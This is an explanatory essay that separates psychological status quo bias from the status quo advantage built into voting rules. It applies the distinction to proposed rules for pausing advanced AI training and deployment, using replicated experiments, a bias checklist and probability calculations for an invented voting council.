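# Status quo bias in minds and in voting rules: how to judge arguments over AI pause rules

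## Pause rules and the two meanings of status quo bias

A pause rule sets who can halt the training or deployment of advanced AI systems, by what vote, and how the halt ends. In training, developers run huge amounts of data through a model on thousands of specialised chips until it acquires its abilities. Deployment means putting the finished model to use, either among the public or inside the company that built it. Legislators, think tanks and independent researchers proposed such rules in 2025 and 2026, and many of these rules make it easier to stop than to continue. For example, a few votes might be enough to halt training while many are needed to resume it, or a company might need a regulator's approval to release a model.

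Lopsided rules like these can be accused of status quo bias. In psychology, the term means an error of judgement in which a person prefers an option because it is the existing one. People who argue about institutions also use it for a voting procedure that gives one option an advantage regardless of what the voters think. The two call for different evidence and different remedies, so an argument that confuses them will usually go wrong. "Status quo" is also ambiguous. Someone who wants training to stop and someone who wants it to continue can each point to something that exists now and accuse the other of favoring it because it exists.

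In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the office of US Representative Whitesides. Such tools would need a rule for using them, and someone would have to set its thresholds.

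### What goes into a pause rule

Most of the argument tends to be about vote counts. The halt threshold is the number or share of votes needed to stop training or deployment. The restart threshold is the number or share needed to resume after a halt, or to deploy. The two need not match. A rule that requires one third of the votes to halt and two thirds to restart is as coherent as one that requires a simple majority for both.

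A halt can also begin without a vote. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagined the US government taking direct control of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive area, and asked how such a project should be able to stop itself. Under her pause protocols, development must halt if it passes set risk thresholds, and either the technical staff or the leadership can call an emergency pause. The project must also pass formal checkpoints, where it may not move to its next stage without a safety case, a documented argument that doing so is acceptably safe.

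The risk thresholds and checkpoints in her list treat a lack of evidence in opposite ways. Under a risk threshold, work continues until someone shows that the model has crossed it, whereas at a checkpoint, work stops until someone shows that continuing is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the science of evaluating AI models is still young, so sometimes nobody will be able to show anything convincing either way. The project would then continue under a threshold but stop at a checkpoint, and that difference can matter more than the vote counts.

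### Four designs

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out the most detailed voting scheme of recent years, for an AGI project that a coalition of democracies would run together. Votes are allocated according to investment, and the United States holds 52% of them. Most decisions need a simple majority, but "major decisions", which include deploying a model, need two thirds of the votes. The main text also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, but the appended draft treaty does not.

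Pausing appears on neither of the plan's two lists of major decisions. If it counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could halt and resume training alone. This is an inference that Forethought does not state, and because both lists are open-ended, pausing might still count as a major decision. The draft treaty also requires a scaling policy agreed by a supermajority, which could easily include conditions for pausing. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Forethought intends these as a guard against the United States seizing the project, but they could be used to stop a data centre for any reason. Forethought warns that many of the plan's specifics are surely wrong.

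Hardware can take the place of a vote. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces an agreed set of rules. All members of a group of approvers, probably major states, must sign each update to the rules. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip whose update has expired locks down. A single state could therefore stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes this as states holding the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Finke considers it a more favourable scenario than an ordinary treaty backed by sanctions, but plans for the treaty because it is the more pessimistic assumption.

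*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further than either. This draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The halt would begin when the agreement enters into force, without a separate vote, and would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades.

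The remaining design leaves the decision to a national regulator. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, going by the date on the press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The idea is not entirely new, since *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had already described the Trump administration's practice as a de facto licensing system with an unpublished framework.

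A rival House bill, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as a discussion draft. It would let the Secretary of Commerce block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and it would add a power to issue emergency halting orders. Jacobs reserves the emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, that power would take effect almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. Congress has passed neither bill.

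### Bias in people, advantage in rules

Status quo bias is people's tendency to prefer an option because they already have it. Suppose a woman's phone contract has run out, and she must choose between signing it again on the same terms and signing another with identical coverage and service that costs a third less. She signs the old one because it is hers. Had she spent the past two years on the cheaper contract, she would have kept that instead. The procedure did not favour her old contract, because there was no automatic renewal and both forms were equally short. If she had chosen it because she knew that the company answers its phone, her preference would have had a reason behind it and would not be a bias just because it favoured the existing option.

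Status quo advantage is the head start that a decision rule gives to whatever happens if no proposal passes, even when every voter is unbiased. Suppose the owners of twenty flats share a beige stairwell, and the house rules require fourteen votes to repaint it. Thirteen owners want blue and seven want beige. All twenty have considered light, dirt and cost, and none favours a colour because it is already on the walls. The stairwell stays beige because blue is one vote short. If it had been blue to begin with, the same twenty people would have kept it blue. The owners' preferences determine the colour only when at least fourteen of them agree. Otherwise, the stairwell keeps its current colour.

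The phone customer has the bias even though no rule gives the status quo an advantage, while the owners have such a rule but no bias. In real institutions the bias and the advantage often occur together, which is part of why people confuse them. A few of the owners might prefer beige out of habit, for example, and then their votes and the fourteen-vote requirement would both favor keeping it.

A voting threshold has no preferences, so someone who calls one "biased" must mean one of two things. They may mean that the people who wrote it were biased, which requires evidence about those people, such as what they said or what they would have written if the status quo had been different. Or they may mean that the threshold gives the status quo too large an advantage, which depends on arithmetic and on a view about which mistakes are worst. Showing that the advantage exists proves very little,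 because drafters often include one deliberately. Most constitutions, for example, are harder to amend than ordinary laws, and few people think this is accidental.

Forethought's plan shows how strongly a voting rule can favor the status quo on its own. A proposal to deploy a model could fail with 60% of the votes, even if all of those votes followed careful and impartial study. Someone who saw only the result could not tell whether the other 40% were timid or had interpreted the evidence differently.

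### Three meanings of "status quo"

In the stairwell, the status quo is obvious. The wall is beige now, it will be beige next year if nobody does anything, and the house rules leave it beige if no motion passes. With advanced AI, the current state, the result of doing nothing and the default under the rules differ.

The current state is the world as it is now, with today's AI systems and no stronger ones. The current course is what happens if nobody intervenes and training continues at its present pace. In most areas of policy the two are similar, because leaving things alone mostly keeps them as they are. In AI, leaving developers alone changes the world fastest, so a halt would preserve the current state by interrupting the current course.

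| | If training continues | If training halts |
|---|---|---|
| **Current state** (today's AI systems, none stronger) | ends | stays |
| **Current course** (training at its present pace) | stays | ends |

Someone who wants training to continue can use the top row to argue that their opponents are attached to the world they know and fear stronger systems mainly for being new. Someone who wants a halt can use the bottom row to argue that their opponents treat a very fast and unusual process as normal and demand proof only from those who would interrupt it. The table supports both accusations of status quo bias equally. Either may be true of particular people, but favouring or opposing a halt is not in itself evidence of the bias, since both options keep one status quo and end another.

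The proof a person demands often shows which baseline they assume. Someone who wants proof of danger before stopping takes the current course for granted, while someone who wants proof of safety before continuing takes the current state for granted. Hastings-Woodhouse's risk thresholds require proof of danger before a pause, and her checkpoints require proof of safety before work continues, so a single project could use both.

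The top right cell of the table holds only for a halt that actually freezes capabilities. Scher and colleagues want such a halt, one that stops dangerous advances but preserves access to current, safe applications. Finke points out that a cap on computing power alone would not freeze capabilities, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models. Scher and colleagues share this worry, so their draft restricts some AI research as well as the size of training runs. A halt in one country would also do little to preserve the state of the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

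Even a complete worldwide halt would change a good deal for the industry. The draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the compute developers had already used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models. Companies would keep their existing systems but lose the right to train new ones at a scale they had already reached. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. "Preserving the current state" here means preserving the current level of AI capability, and a critic may fairly point out that much else would change.

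The third meaning is the fallback, which is what the rule itself prescribes when no proposal gets enough votes. Drafters can make it match the current state, the current course, or neither. Aarne and Petrie describe several versions of the chip scheme that differ in little besides the fallback. In the strictest, every chip locks down if the approvers fail to agree on the next update. This would end both the current course and the current state, because the chips that run today's AI services would stop along with those that train new models. In the basic version, a majority of approvers can extend the old rules, so one holdout cannot force a lockdown and development continues under the rules last agreed. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a baseline ruleset, a restrictive set of rules to which chips would revert on expiry. It could permit most ordinary uses of AI and block the research that leads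 to stronger systems, which comes close to making the current state the fallback. Early versions of the technology probably could not support it.

Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that one might welcome the single-state veto as a guarantee that AI development proceeds only with the consent of every major stakeholder. The veto's appeal depends heavily on the fallback, since a veto that returns the world to today's AI services is much milder than one that switches them off.

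The American bills differ on the same point. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays unreleased unless the regulator approves it, so inaction preserves the current state for the public. Under the SAFE AI Act's emergency power, a model stays in use unless the Secretary of Commerce acts, so inaction preserves the current course. Requiring approval before release does not by itself stop training, so a company waiting for a licence could go on building the next model. The public would then see the current state preserved, while the company's staff would see the current course continue.

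### The example council

These distinctions are easier to work with in an invented body than in any of the real proposals. It has 15 members, each with one vote, and nobody abstains. Six votes halt training, and ten votes restart it or approve deployment. Ten out of 15 is the two thirds that Forethought asks for before deployment. The low halt threshold is a weaker form of the veto in the chip scheme, where a single refusal would be enough.

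Halting training takes six votes and restarting it takes ten, so however the fifteen members divide, either those who want a halt or those who want to continue have enough votes, but never both. The council therefore cannot halt training in the morning and restart it in the afternoon unless a member changes their mind. If restarting took only nine votes, a council split six to nine could do so every day. The drawback of the ten-vote threshold is that any six members who halt training can also keep it halted by themselves.

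The council's fallback changes once training is halted. If no motion passes, training continues before any halt but stays off after one. A new model cannot be deployed until ten members agree.

Now suppose that all fifteen members study the evidence with no attachment to what exists, and that nine conclude training should continue while six conclude it should stop. Training stops and remains stopped, so the minority prevails even though no member has status quo bias. Nor does the rule protect whatever is in place. When the members sat down, continued training was the default, and six votes could overturn it. Once training stops, the halt is the default, and overturning it takes ten votes. The rule favours a halt in both situations. A critic who says that this council's rule favours the status quo is right if they mean the current state, which a halt preserves, but wrong if they mean the current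 course, which is continued training.

Voters can also be biased when the rule gives neither side an advantage. Suppose both thresholds are eight and nine members would favour a halt on the evidence. Three of the nine vote to continue anyway, because training is already under way and stopping feels drastic. The motion gets six votes and fails, though six would have been enough under the original halt threshold. An advantage in the rule can therefore make up for a bias among the voters, and a critic who removes the advantage without checking for the bias may make the council's decisions worse.

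To judge a charge of status quo bias against a rule like this one, it is best to settle first which status quo the accuser means, because the other questions depend on it. The second question is whether the members, or those who chose the numbers six and ten, favor that status quo because it is the existing one. The third is how often such a council would halt, and stay halted, if its members had no bias at all, which is a matter of arithmetic. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test to check people for bias. Under this test, anyone who thinks a change in one direction is bad must say whether the opposite change would be bad too and, if so, why the present value should be the best one. The test has limits that matter for an AI halt, since a preference for the current state may pass it because there are good reasons for that preference, and those reasons need weighing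 on their merits. The last question is whether ten members would ever vote to restart, since the case for a pause may not justify a halt that nobody can lift.

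## Look for status quo bias in the people arguing

We can easily invent three biased council members, but it is much harder to show that a real senator or chief scientist reasons as they did. Economists and psychologists have studied status quo bias since the 1980s, mostly with students and online volunteers who made small or imaginary choices. Nobody seems to have run their classic experiments on a decision to halt AI training, so anyone who applies the results to such a decision is extrapolating.

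### The same options with a different label

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of imaginary decisions and changed only how they described the options. In one question, the student receives an inheritance from a great-uncle and chooses between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read that the inheritance was cash, and others that much of it was already in one of the four investments and could be moved with almost no tax or fees. Someone who cares only about risk and return should choose the same investment either way. Yet 47% chose municipal bonds when the portfolio already held them, 32% when the inheritance was cash, and 21% when the portfolio held something else.

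Only 19 students saw the version with the bonds already in place, so single figures like these are rough. The overall pattern is firmer. In 46 of 66 comparisons, an option did best as the status quo, less well on a neutral list, and worst as an alternative to something else. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all the answers and fitted two lines to them:

- share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share on a neutral list
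- share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × its share on a neutral list

If half of people would pick an option from a neutral list, about 59% pick it when it is the status quo and about 41% pick it when another option is the status quo.

An effect of that size could decide a close vote. Suppose five of the example council's fifteen members would choose a halt from a neutral list and ten would choose to train, but all of them treat the current policy as the status quo. If training is under way, the formula gives the halt about 4.2 votes on average, and it fails. If training is off, the halt has about 6.7 supporters, which leaves 8.3 votes for restarting when the rule requires ten. Unbiased members would have restarted training. The same fifteen people would therefore keep whichever policy was already in place. Students filling in a questionnaire are a poor model of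 such a council, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the bias weakened as people's preferences grew stronger, so it would probably affect undecided members most.

The people who write a pause rule may have the same problem with its numbers. In another question, students played a water commissioner dividing a scarce supply between a town and its farmers. All of them read the same facts about demand, but the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version. On average, the students gave the town 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively, so a difference of 200,000 in the old figure moved the decision by about 50,000. A drafter who inherits a two-thirds requirement or a compute ceiling from an earlier text might stay close to it just because it was already there.

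Unlike people who inherit something, those defending a training run usually chose it themselves. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also tested this situation, using an imaginary airline that leases its fleet one year at a time and can switch for free. Among students who began with a forecast of bad business, 43% leased the large fleet. Among students who began with a good forecast and then received the bad one, 57% leased it. The groups had only 23 and 28 members, so the gap could easily be chance. If the gap is real, the same pattern would be a concern in a developer that scaled up when the risks looked small and has since seen worse test results.

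People with real experience of the options also tend to stay put. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a 1991 study in which the economists Hartman, Doane and Woo asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who already had much more reliable service than the others, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, unreliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% wanted the reliable kind. The households weren't randomly assigned to their service, and a family used to power cuts may have bought a gas cooker and a torch, so some of the gap may be due to sensible preferences rather than bias, though probably not all of it.

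Random assignment deals with that objection. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord also describe, students were randomly given either a mug or a large chocolate bar and could then swap one for the other. About half should have received the gift they liked less, yet around 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord caution that the students may have become fond of their mugs within minutes, and that fondness is a feeling rather than a mistake. This defence is weaker in judgements about public policy, because an official's fondness for the existing arrangement doesn't benefit anyone else.

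### What held up and what shrank

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) calculated that the classic study had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. After registering their plans, they repeated four of its questions with 311 and then 316 American online participants. The bias reappeared in the questions about splitting a road safety budget, investing, and choosing a college job. The question about the colour of a new car gave little or no support for it.

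Of the four, the safety budget produced the strongest bias. In the first round, the odds that a participant chose a given split were at least 2.47 times as high when it was the current split as when a different split was current. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people know which colours they like but have no ready preference about road safety budgets, and that a public budget looks as if many others have already checked it. Their data could not test these explanations. If the explanations are right, a decision to halt AI training is much more like the budget than the choice of car colour, because few people have settled preferences about training runs.

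The mug effect was still clear outside the classroom, but much smaller. *The Endowment Effect in the General Population* (Fehr and Kübler, 2022) describes an experiment in which interviewers gave members of a representative German household panel either a towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about five euros, and offered a swap at the end of the interview. People swapped in 32% of about 2,800 decisions, compared with the 50% expected if they had no attachment to the item they were given. In the classroom, 90% kept their mug or chocolate, though the objects and procedure were different.

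Ziano and colleagues got mixed results in 2020 when they repeated several experiments on ownership. In the design from Mandel's *Beyond mere ownership* (2002), owners again priced an object higher than non-owners did, by about as much as in the original study. In another design, the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices shrank from about one standard deviation to a tenth of one or less.

Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) warn in *Defaults versus framing* that selective reporting may have inflated the published effects of defaults, which are options that take effect unless people opt out. If someone quotes a dramatic figure from this literature in a debate about AI, the true figure is probably smaller.

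The most recent replication concerns inaction inertia, a related tendency in which people who have passed up one chance to act also pass up the next. Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Inaction Inertia Effect*, tested it in Brazil and found it in every scenario except one about a frequent flyer programme. On this evidence, a government that declined to halt a training run in spring may be less inclined to halt a similar one in autumn, which would be a bias in favour of the current course.

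### Causes, and what each predicts about a halt

**Loss aversion** is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to imagine running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, better located one. Students who started in the new building wanted an average rent cut of 22.4% to move to the old one. Those who started in the old building would accept a rise equivalent to only 10.1% to move to the new one. Students put more weight on a building when giving it up than when gaining it.

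Loss aversion can push people towards or away from a halt to AI development, depending on what they count as already theirs. Someone who starts from the current state sees the jobs or security that stronger systems might destroy as losses, and the medicines they might help discover as gains, so loss aversion favours a halt. Someone who starts from the current course already counts the medicines and the national lead as theirs, and so sees a halt as a loss.

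The wording of a memo can set this starting point. Bostrom and Ord cite an experiment on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described a programme as certain to save 200, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble, but 22% did when they described the same programme as certain to let 400 die.

Loss aversion may explain less than its popularity suggests. Fehr and Kübler measured their German respondents' loss aversion with imaginary bets and found no connection with who swapped the towel or the notebook. Other studies have found one, and some suggest that it appears only when researchers measure loss aversion in the same kind of choice they are trying to explain. So showing that an opponent is cautious about losses in general doesn't show that this caution explains their view on AI.

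**Omission bias** is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes an earlier experiment in which people imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children. Many participants refused a vaccine that was safer than the flu. On average, those participants would accept a vaccine risk of about 5 in 10,000, half the risk from the flu.

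In everyday decisions, omission bias and status quo bias are hard to tell apart because keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing. Ritov and Baron's *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (1992) separated them with stories in which change happens unless someone acts. Participants still preferred doing nothing, even though that brought the change. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo. Much of what looked like status quo bias may therefore have been reluctance to act. Probably not all of it was, because Baron and Ritov report that a study by Schweitzer found status quo bias where neither option was inaction, and their own later experiments also found some status quo bias that did not depend on omission bias.

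AI development resembles those stories, since stronger systems arrive unless someone stops them. Attachment to the current state should make people favour a halt, while reluctance to act should make them favour letting training run, and the same person may feel both. Who has to act depends on the rule, so an official who is reluctant to act would leave a dangerous model on the market under the SAFE AI Act's emergency power but leave it unreleased under the MONITOR Act. A critic who attributes both results to the official's views on AI might be wrong, because the same reluctance could explain both.

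Anticipated regret probably strengthens the reluctance. In one of Baron and Ritov's experiments, one investor switches shares and another keeps the same ones. Each earns 6,000 shekels and learns that the other choice would have earned 10,000. Of 62 students, 42 thought the investor who had kept the same shares would feel better. When both investors had ended up with the better outcome, 36 thought the one who had switched would feel better and 24 chose the one who had not, though that difference could be due to chance. This suggests that officials making decisions about AI will avoid whichever choice looks like their own doing if they expect to be blamed.

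**Sunk costs** are money, time or effort already spent that can't be recovered. People often treat them as a reason to go on. In arguments over an AI pause, they mostly favour continuing, because companies have already bought the chips and spent months on a training run. A careful defender of the run would ignore what has already been spent and compare the cost of finishing with the value of the finished model. After a halt, officials may instead defend the halt because their government has already built an inspection agency and used up diplomatic goodwill on a treaty.

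**Mere existence** is the simplest proposed cause. People tend to assume that what exists is good, and that what has existed for longer is better. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) tested a similar idea in four studies with 2,454 online participants. One study used aerogel, an extremely light porous material that few people had heard of. According to *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)* (Wu, 2025), some participants read that aerogel was invented 15 years before they were born, and others that it was invented 15 years after. The first group rated its effect on society more favourably. In the other three studies, participants' age when a real technology appeared strongly predicted their attitudes towards it.

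Wu, who was planning a replication, notes that participants could have looked up aerogel's true date during the study. If the effect is real, it should make most adults warier of advanced AI than its risks alone would justify, because they remember the world without it. That doesn't mean their wariness is wrong. Aerogel is harmless, and the experiment shows how people treat age when they know little else about a technology. People who have read about AI incidents know much more. The effect should also fade and then reverse as AI ages. Someone who grew up with a new model every few months might see that pace as normal and a halt as strange.

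### Nebel's question

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines status quo bias as preferring an option at least partly because it is the status quo, whether or not the person is aware of that motive. An opponent who gives other reasons for a preference may therefore still be biased. Nebel, who thinks the bias is sometimes rational, suggests asking whether the person would keep the preference on learning that the option was not the status quo. The answer is good evidence of whether the bias is present. If they would keep the preference, something else about the option probably explains it.

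If an engineer wants a training run to continue, we can ask whether the engineer would vote to start it if it had not begun, with the same evidence about its risks and the same amount left to pay. If a senator wants to stop stronger systems from appearing, we can ask whether she would vote to withdraw one that a company had released last month. If she would let it stay, she may prefer today's systems only because they are today's. But she may also have an honest reason, such as that hospitals would already depend on the new model and withdrawing it would hurt patients, so we have to consider her answer before concluding that she is biased.

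The date in the senator's case matters, because ten years of use without disaster would be evidence that the imagined system was safe, and she would be right to change her mind. With AI, it is hard to change which option exists without also changing what people know about it, so a careless version of Nebel's question will make people who are only responding to evidence look biased. It is also unclear which status quo is meant. Nebel suggests treating the bias in such cases as a bias towards whatever the person regards as the status quo, so the critic has to find out what that is first.

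Asking people directly has a further weakness. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to the students afterwards, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they themselves would. A politician speaking in public will be no more likely to admit it. Their past statements are better evidence. If a lawmaker said two years ago that nobody should build a certain kind of system without proof that it was safe, and now says that nobody should withdraw it without proof of harm because companies have built it, the lawmaker has favored the status quo both times. Unless new evidence arrived in between, this is about as strong as evidence of bias in a single person gets.

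### What the polls can show

Polls regularly find support for slowing AI down. The think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and found 51% in favour of a temporary pause on some kinds of AI development, 25% against and 20% neutral (*New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 2023). In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% favoured a pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, and 16% opposed it. In May 2026, 71% said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

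None of this is evidence of status quo bias. A respondent may have weighed the risks and decided that a pause was worth it, or may have barely thought about it and agreed with the experts mentioned in Verasight's question. A poll records a preference but doesn't show whether the respondent would still hold it if the status quo were different.

One survey experiment did vary the wording. In April 2023, after critics objected that its question mentioned technology leaders who backed a pause but nobody who opposed it, YouGov split respondents into three groups. One was asked only whether they supported or opposed a six-month pause, one first read an argument or endorsement in favour, and one first read both sides. Support was 58%, 61% and 60%, so the wording made very little difference. But all three groups were asked about a pause as a departure from the current course, so the experiment could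 not show whether the status quo affected their answers.

Other studies leave the same gap. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), based on a large survey of American opinion, included versions of an item about supporting or opposing regulation that slows AI down, but the researchers did not vary the wording systematically because of concerns about length. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the positive ones lowered support for regulation. People who want less regulation of a technology after learning something good about it are responding to information rather than to a default.

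A proper test would copy the inheritance question. One group would read that training of stronger systems is under way and choose whether to halt it. A second group would read that an agreement has already halted training and choose whether to lift the halt. A third would choose between training and no training, with neither described as the status quo. If many more people favoured a halt in the second group than in the first, that would be good evidence of status quo bias in the public. Comparing both groups with the third would indicate how much each description had changed people's choices. No published survey seems to have done this.

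### The opposite error

People can also favour an option because it is new. Bostrom and Ord accuse opponents of human enhancement of status quo bias, but concede that those opponents could accuse them of favouring novelty. The same could happen in arguments over AI, where a company may call its latest model progress before anyone knows what it is good for. A reader can test for this bias by adapting Nebel's question and asking whether the person would still want the system if it were ten years old and the company were proposing to bring it back.

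People also differ in how readily they part with what they have. Fehr and Kübler found that respondents who swapped their gift were more likely to own shares and to move home within Germany during the following year. People who start AI companies may well be quicker than most to part with what they have, and may underrate how much others stand to lose. Nobody appears to have checked, so a critic who assumes this is judging people's psychology without evidence, as is a critic who calls every supporter of a pause timid.

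### Signs in a speech or memo

A single phrase is weak evidence of status quo bias, since people with good reasons often express them lazily. Hearing several of the following together is a reason to ask Nebel's question aloud.

- The writer gives past spending as a reason to go on. "We have already put two billion dollars into this run" says nothing about whether the next hundred million is worth spending.
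- One side's losses appear in detail and the other side's do not appear at all. A memo for a halt may count the jobs at risk and omit the treatments that would arrive later. A memo against one may count the lost lead over China and omit the accidents that a halt would prevent. Rewriting the memo from the opposite starting point takes ten minutes and is often revealing.
- The existing arrangement has a paragraph of its own, while the alternatives appear only as changes to it. The status quo version of the safety budget question had this form, with options such as keeping the present amounts or cutting one programme by 10%.
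- Words such as "drastic", "unprecedented" or "the way we have always done it" stand where a reason should be. A halt may be unprecedented, but so is training at the present scale.
- The speaker is more concerned with being responsible than with what happens. "I will not be the one who shut this down" and "I will not put my name to this approval" are both signs of omission bias, and they favour opposite outcomes.
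- "Next-generation" or "outdated" does the arguing, with no mention of what the new system does better.

A memo is much less likely to rest on status quo bias if its author names a test result that would change the recommendation, or explains why the preferred option would be worth choosing even if it were not already in place. Bias is also less likely if the author supported a halt while training was under way and later supports lifting it because test results improved, since the author favored changing the existing situation both times.

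## Measure how far the rule favours one side

Even if all fifteen members of the example council pass Nebel's question, so that each would hold the same view whichever policy was already in place, their voting rule can still favour a halt. We can calculate by how much.

### The chance of reaching six votes

Suppose a new test result arrives and the council votes on halting training. Each member votes to halt with the same probability, p, and no vote depends on any other. The chance that exactly k members vote to halt is

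C(15, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(15 − k)

where C(15, k) is the number of different groups of k that fifteen people can form. Training halts if k is six or more, so the chance of a halt is the sum of this expression from k = 6 to k = 15. The table gives the same kind of sum for four halt thresholds.

| Votes needed to halt | p = 0.3 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 6 (example council) | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
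| 7 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 8 (simple majority) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

At p = 0.3, most members usually want to continue. A simple majority rule would halt training about 5% of the time, while the six-vote rule halts it 28% of the time. Raising the threshold from six votes to seven cuts that to 13%. Drafters who pick 40% or two thirds because it sounds reasonable may not realise how much that choice affects the outcome.

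The six-vote rule and a simple majority give different results only when exactly six or seven members vote to halt. That happens in 23% of votes at p = 0.3, 38% at p = 0.4 and 35% at p = 0.5. A critic of the lower threshold can object only to the results of those votes.

Some real rules that look just as lopsided change the result far less often. Switzerland requires some proposals to win a majority of both voters and cantons. Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, report that 228 of the 413 Swiss referendums between 1866 and 2015 failed, but only nine failed because of the double requirement. The figure may understate the rule's effect, because politicians have little reason to propose something they expect the cantons to reject.

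*Are World Leaders Loss Averse?* (Gould and Rablen, 2019) uses another measure of how far a rule favours one side, adapted from Coleman's 1971 work. It separates a voter's power to get a motion passed from the power to block one. In the example council at p = 0.5, if training has survived a vote, there is a 40% chance that any given member could have halted it by switching sides. If the council has halted training, there is a 7% chance that any given member could have saved it. With a simple majority, both figures are 21%.

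### What independence leaves out

Real members would read the same test results and talk to each other, so their votes would tend to move together. Suppose half of all test results are alarming, and each member then votes to halt with probability 0.5. The other half are reassuring, and the probability is 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the six-vote rule now halts training 43% of the time instead of 28%, and a simple majority does so 25% of the time instead of 5%. If an alarming result raises the probability to 0.7, the two rules halt training almost equally often, 50% and 48% of the time. The threshold matters most when members are divided, and a calculation that treats their votes as independent will probably overstate how often that happens.

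The calculation also does not account for voting blocs. If one government appoints six of the members and tells them how to vote, it can halt training however the other nine vote. A critic measuring how lopsided a real council is should therefore check who appoints its members as well as its thresholds.

Repeated votes make the chance of a halt harder to estimate. If the council votes every quarter at p = 0.3 and members decide afresh each time, the chance of at least one halt within a year is 73%. Real members mostly keep their opinions between meetings, so the true chance would lie between 28%, the chance in a single vote, and 73%. The same problem arises in the chip scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, where any single approver can refuse to sign the next update, and updates might fall due every three months. If five approvers each independently refused one time in ten, 41% of updates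 would face at least one refusal.

Finally, the threshold itself may change how people vote. A member who would cast a protest vote when a halt needs eight votes might hesitate when it needs six. The formula doesn't measure how large this effect would be.

### Six to halt, ten to continue

Suppose all fifteen members of a body vote on the standing question of whether training should be running. A rule that lets any six of them halt training is then the same as a rule that requires ten to agree for it to continue, because if fewer than six vote to halt, at least ten vote to continue. The first description sounds like a safeguard for a minority, and the second sounds like a demand for broad consent. In general, if h votes out of N can halt training, N − h + 1 votes are needed to keep it going.

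The two versions can give different results when members are absent. Suppose three members are absent, five vote to halt and seven vote to continue. If halting takes six votes, training continues, because the halt is one vote short. If continuing takes ten votes, training stops, because continuing is three votes short. An absence in effect counts as a vote to continue under the first version and a vote to halt under the second. If the council never meets, training continues under the first and stops under the second. Abstentions can also favour one side. In the qualified majority voting of the EU's Council of Ministers, according to Gould and Rablen, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

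The sum of the halt and restart thresholds also matters. In the example council it is 16, one more than the membership. If the sum is 15 or less, at least one split gives each camp enough votes to undo what the other has done. At p = 0.4, thresholds of six and nine produce one such split, six to nine, which occurs 21% of the time. Thresholds of five and eight produce three, which together occur 57% of the time. Gould and Rablen exclude rules under which a group and all its opponents could both get their way, because no serious organisation could work with them. A waiting period between votes would slow the reversals without ending them.

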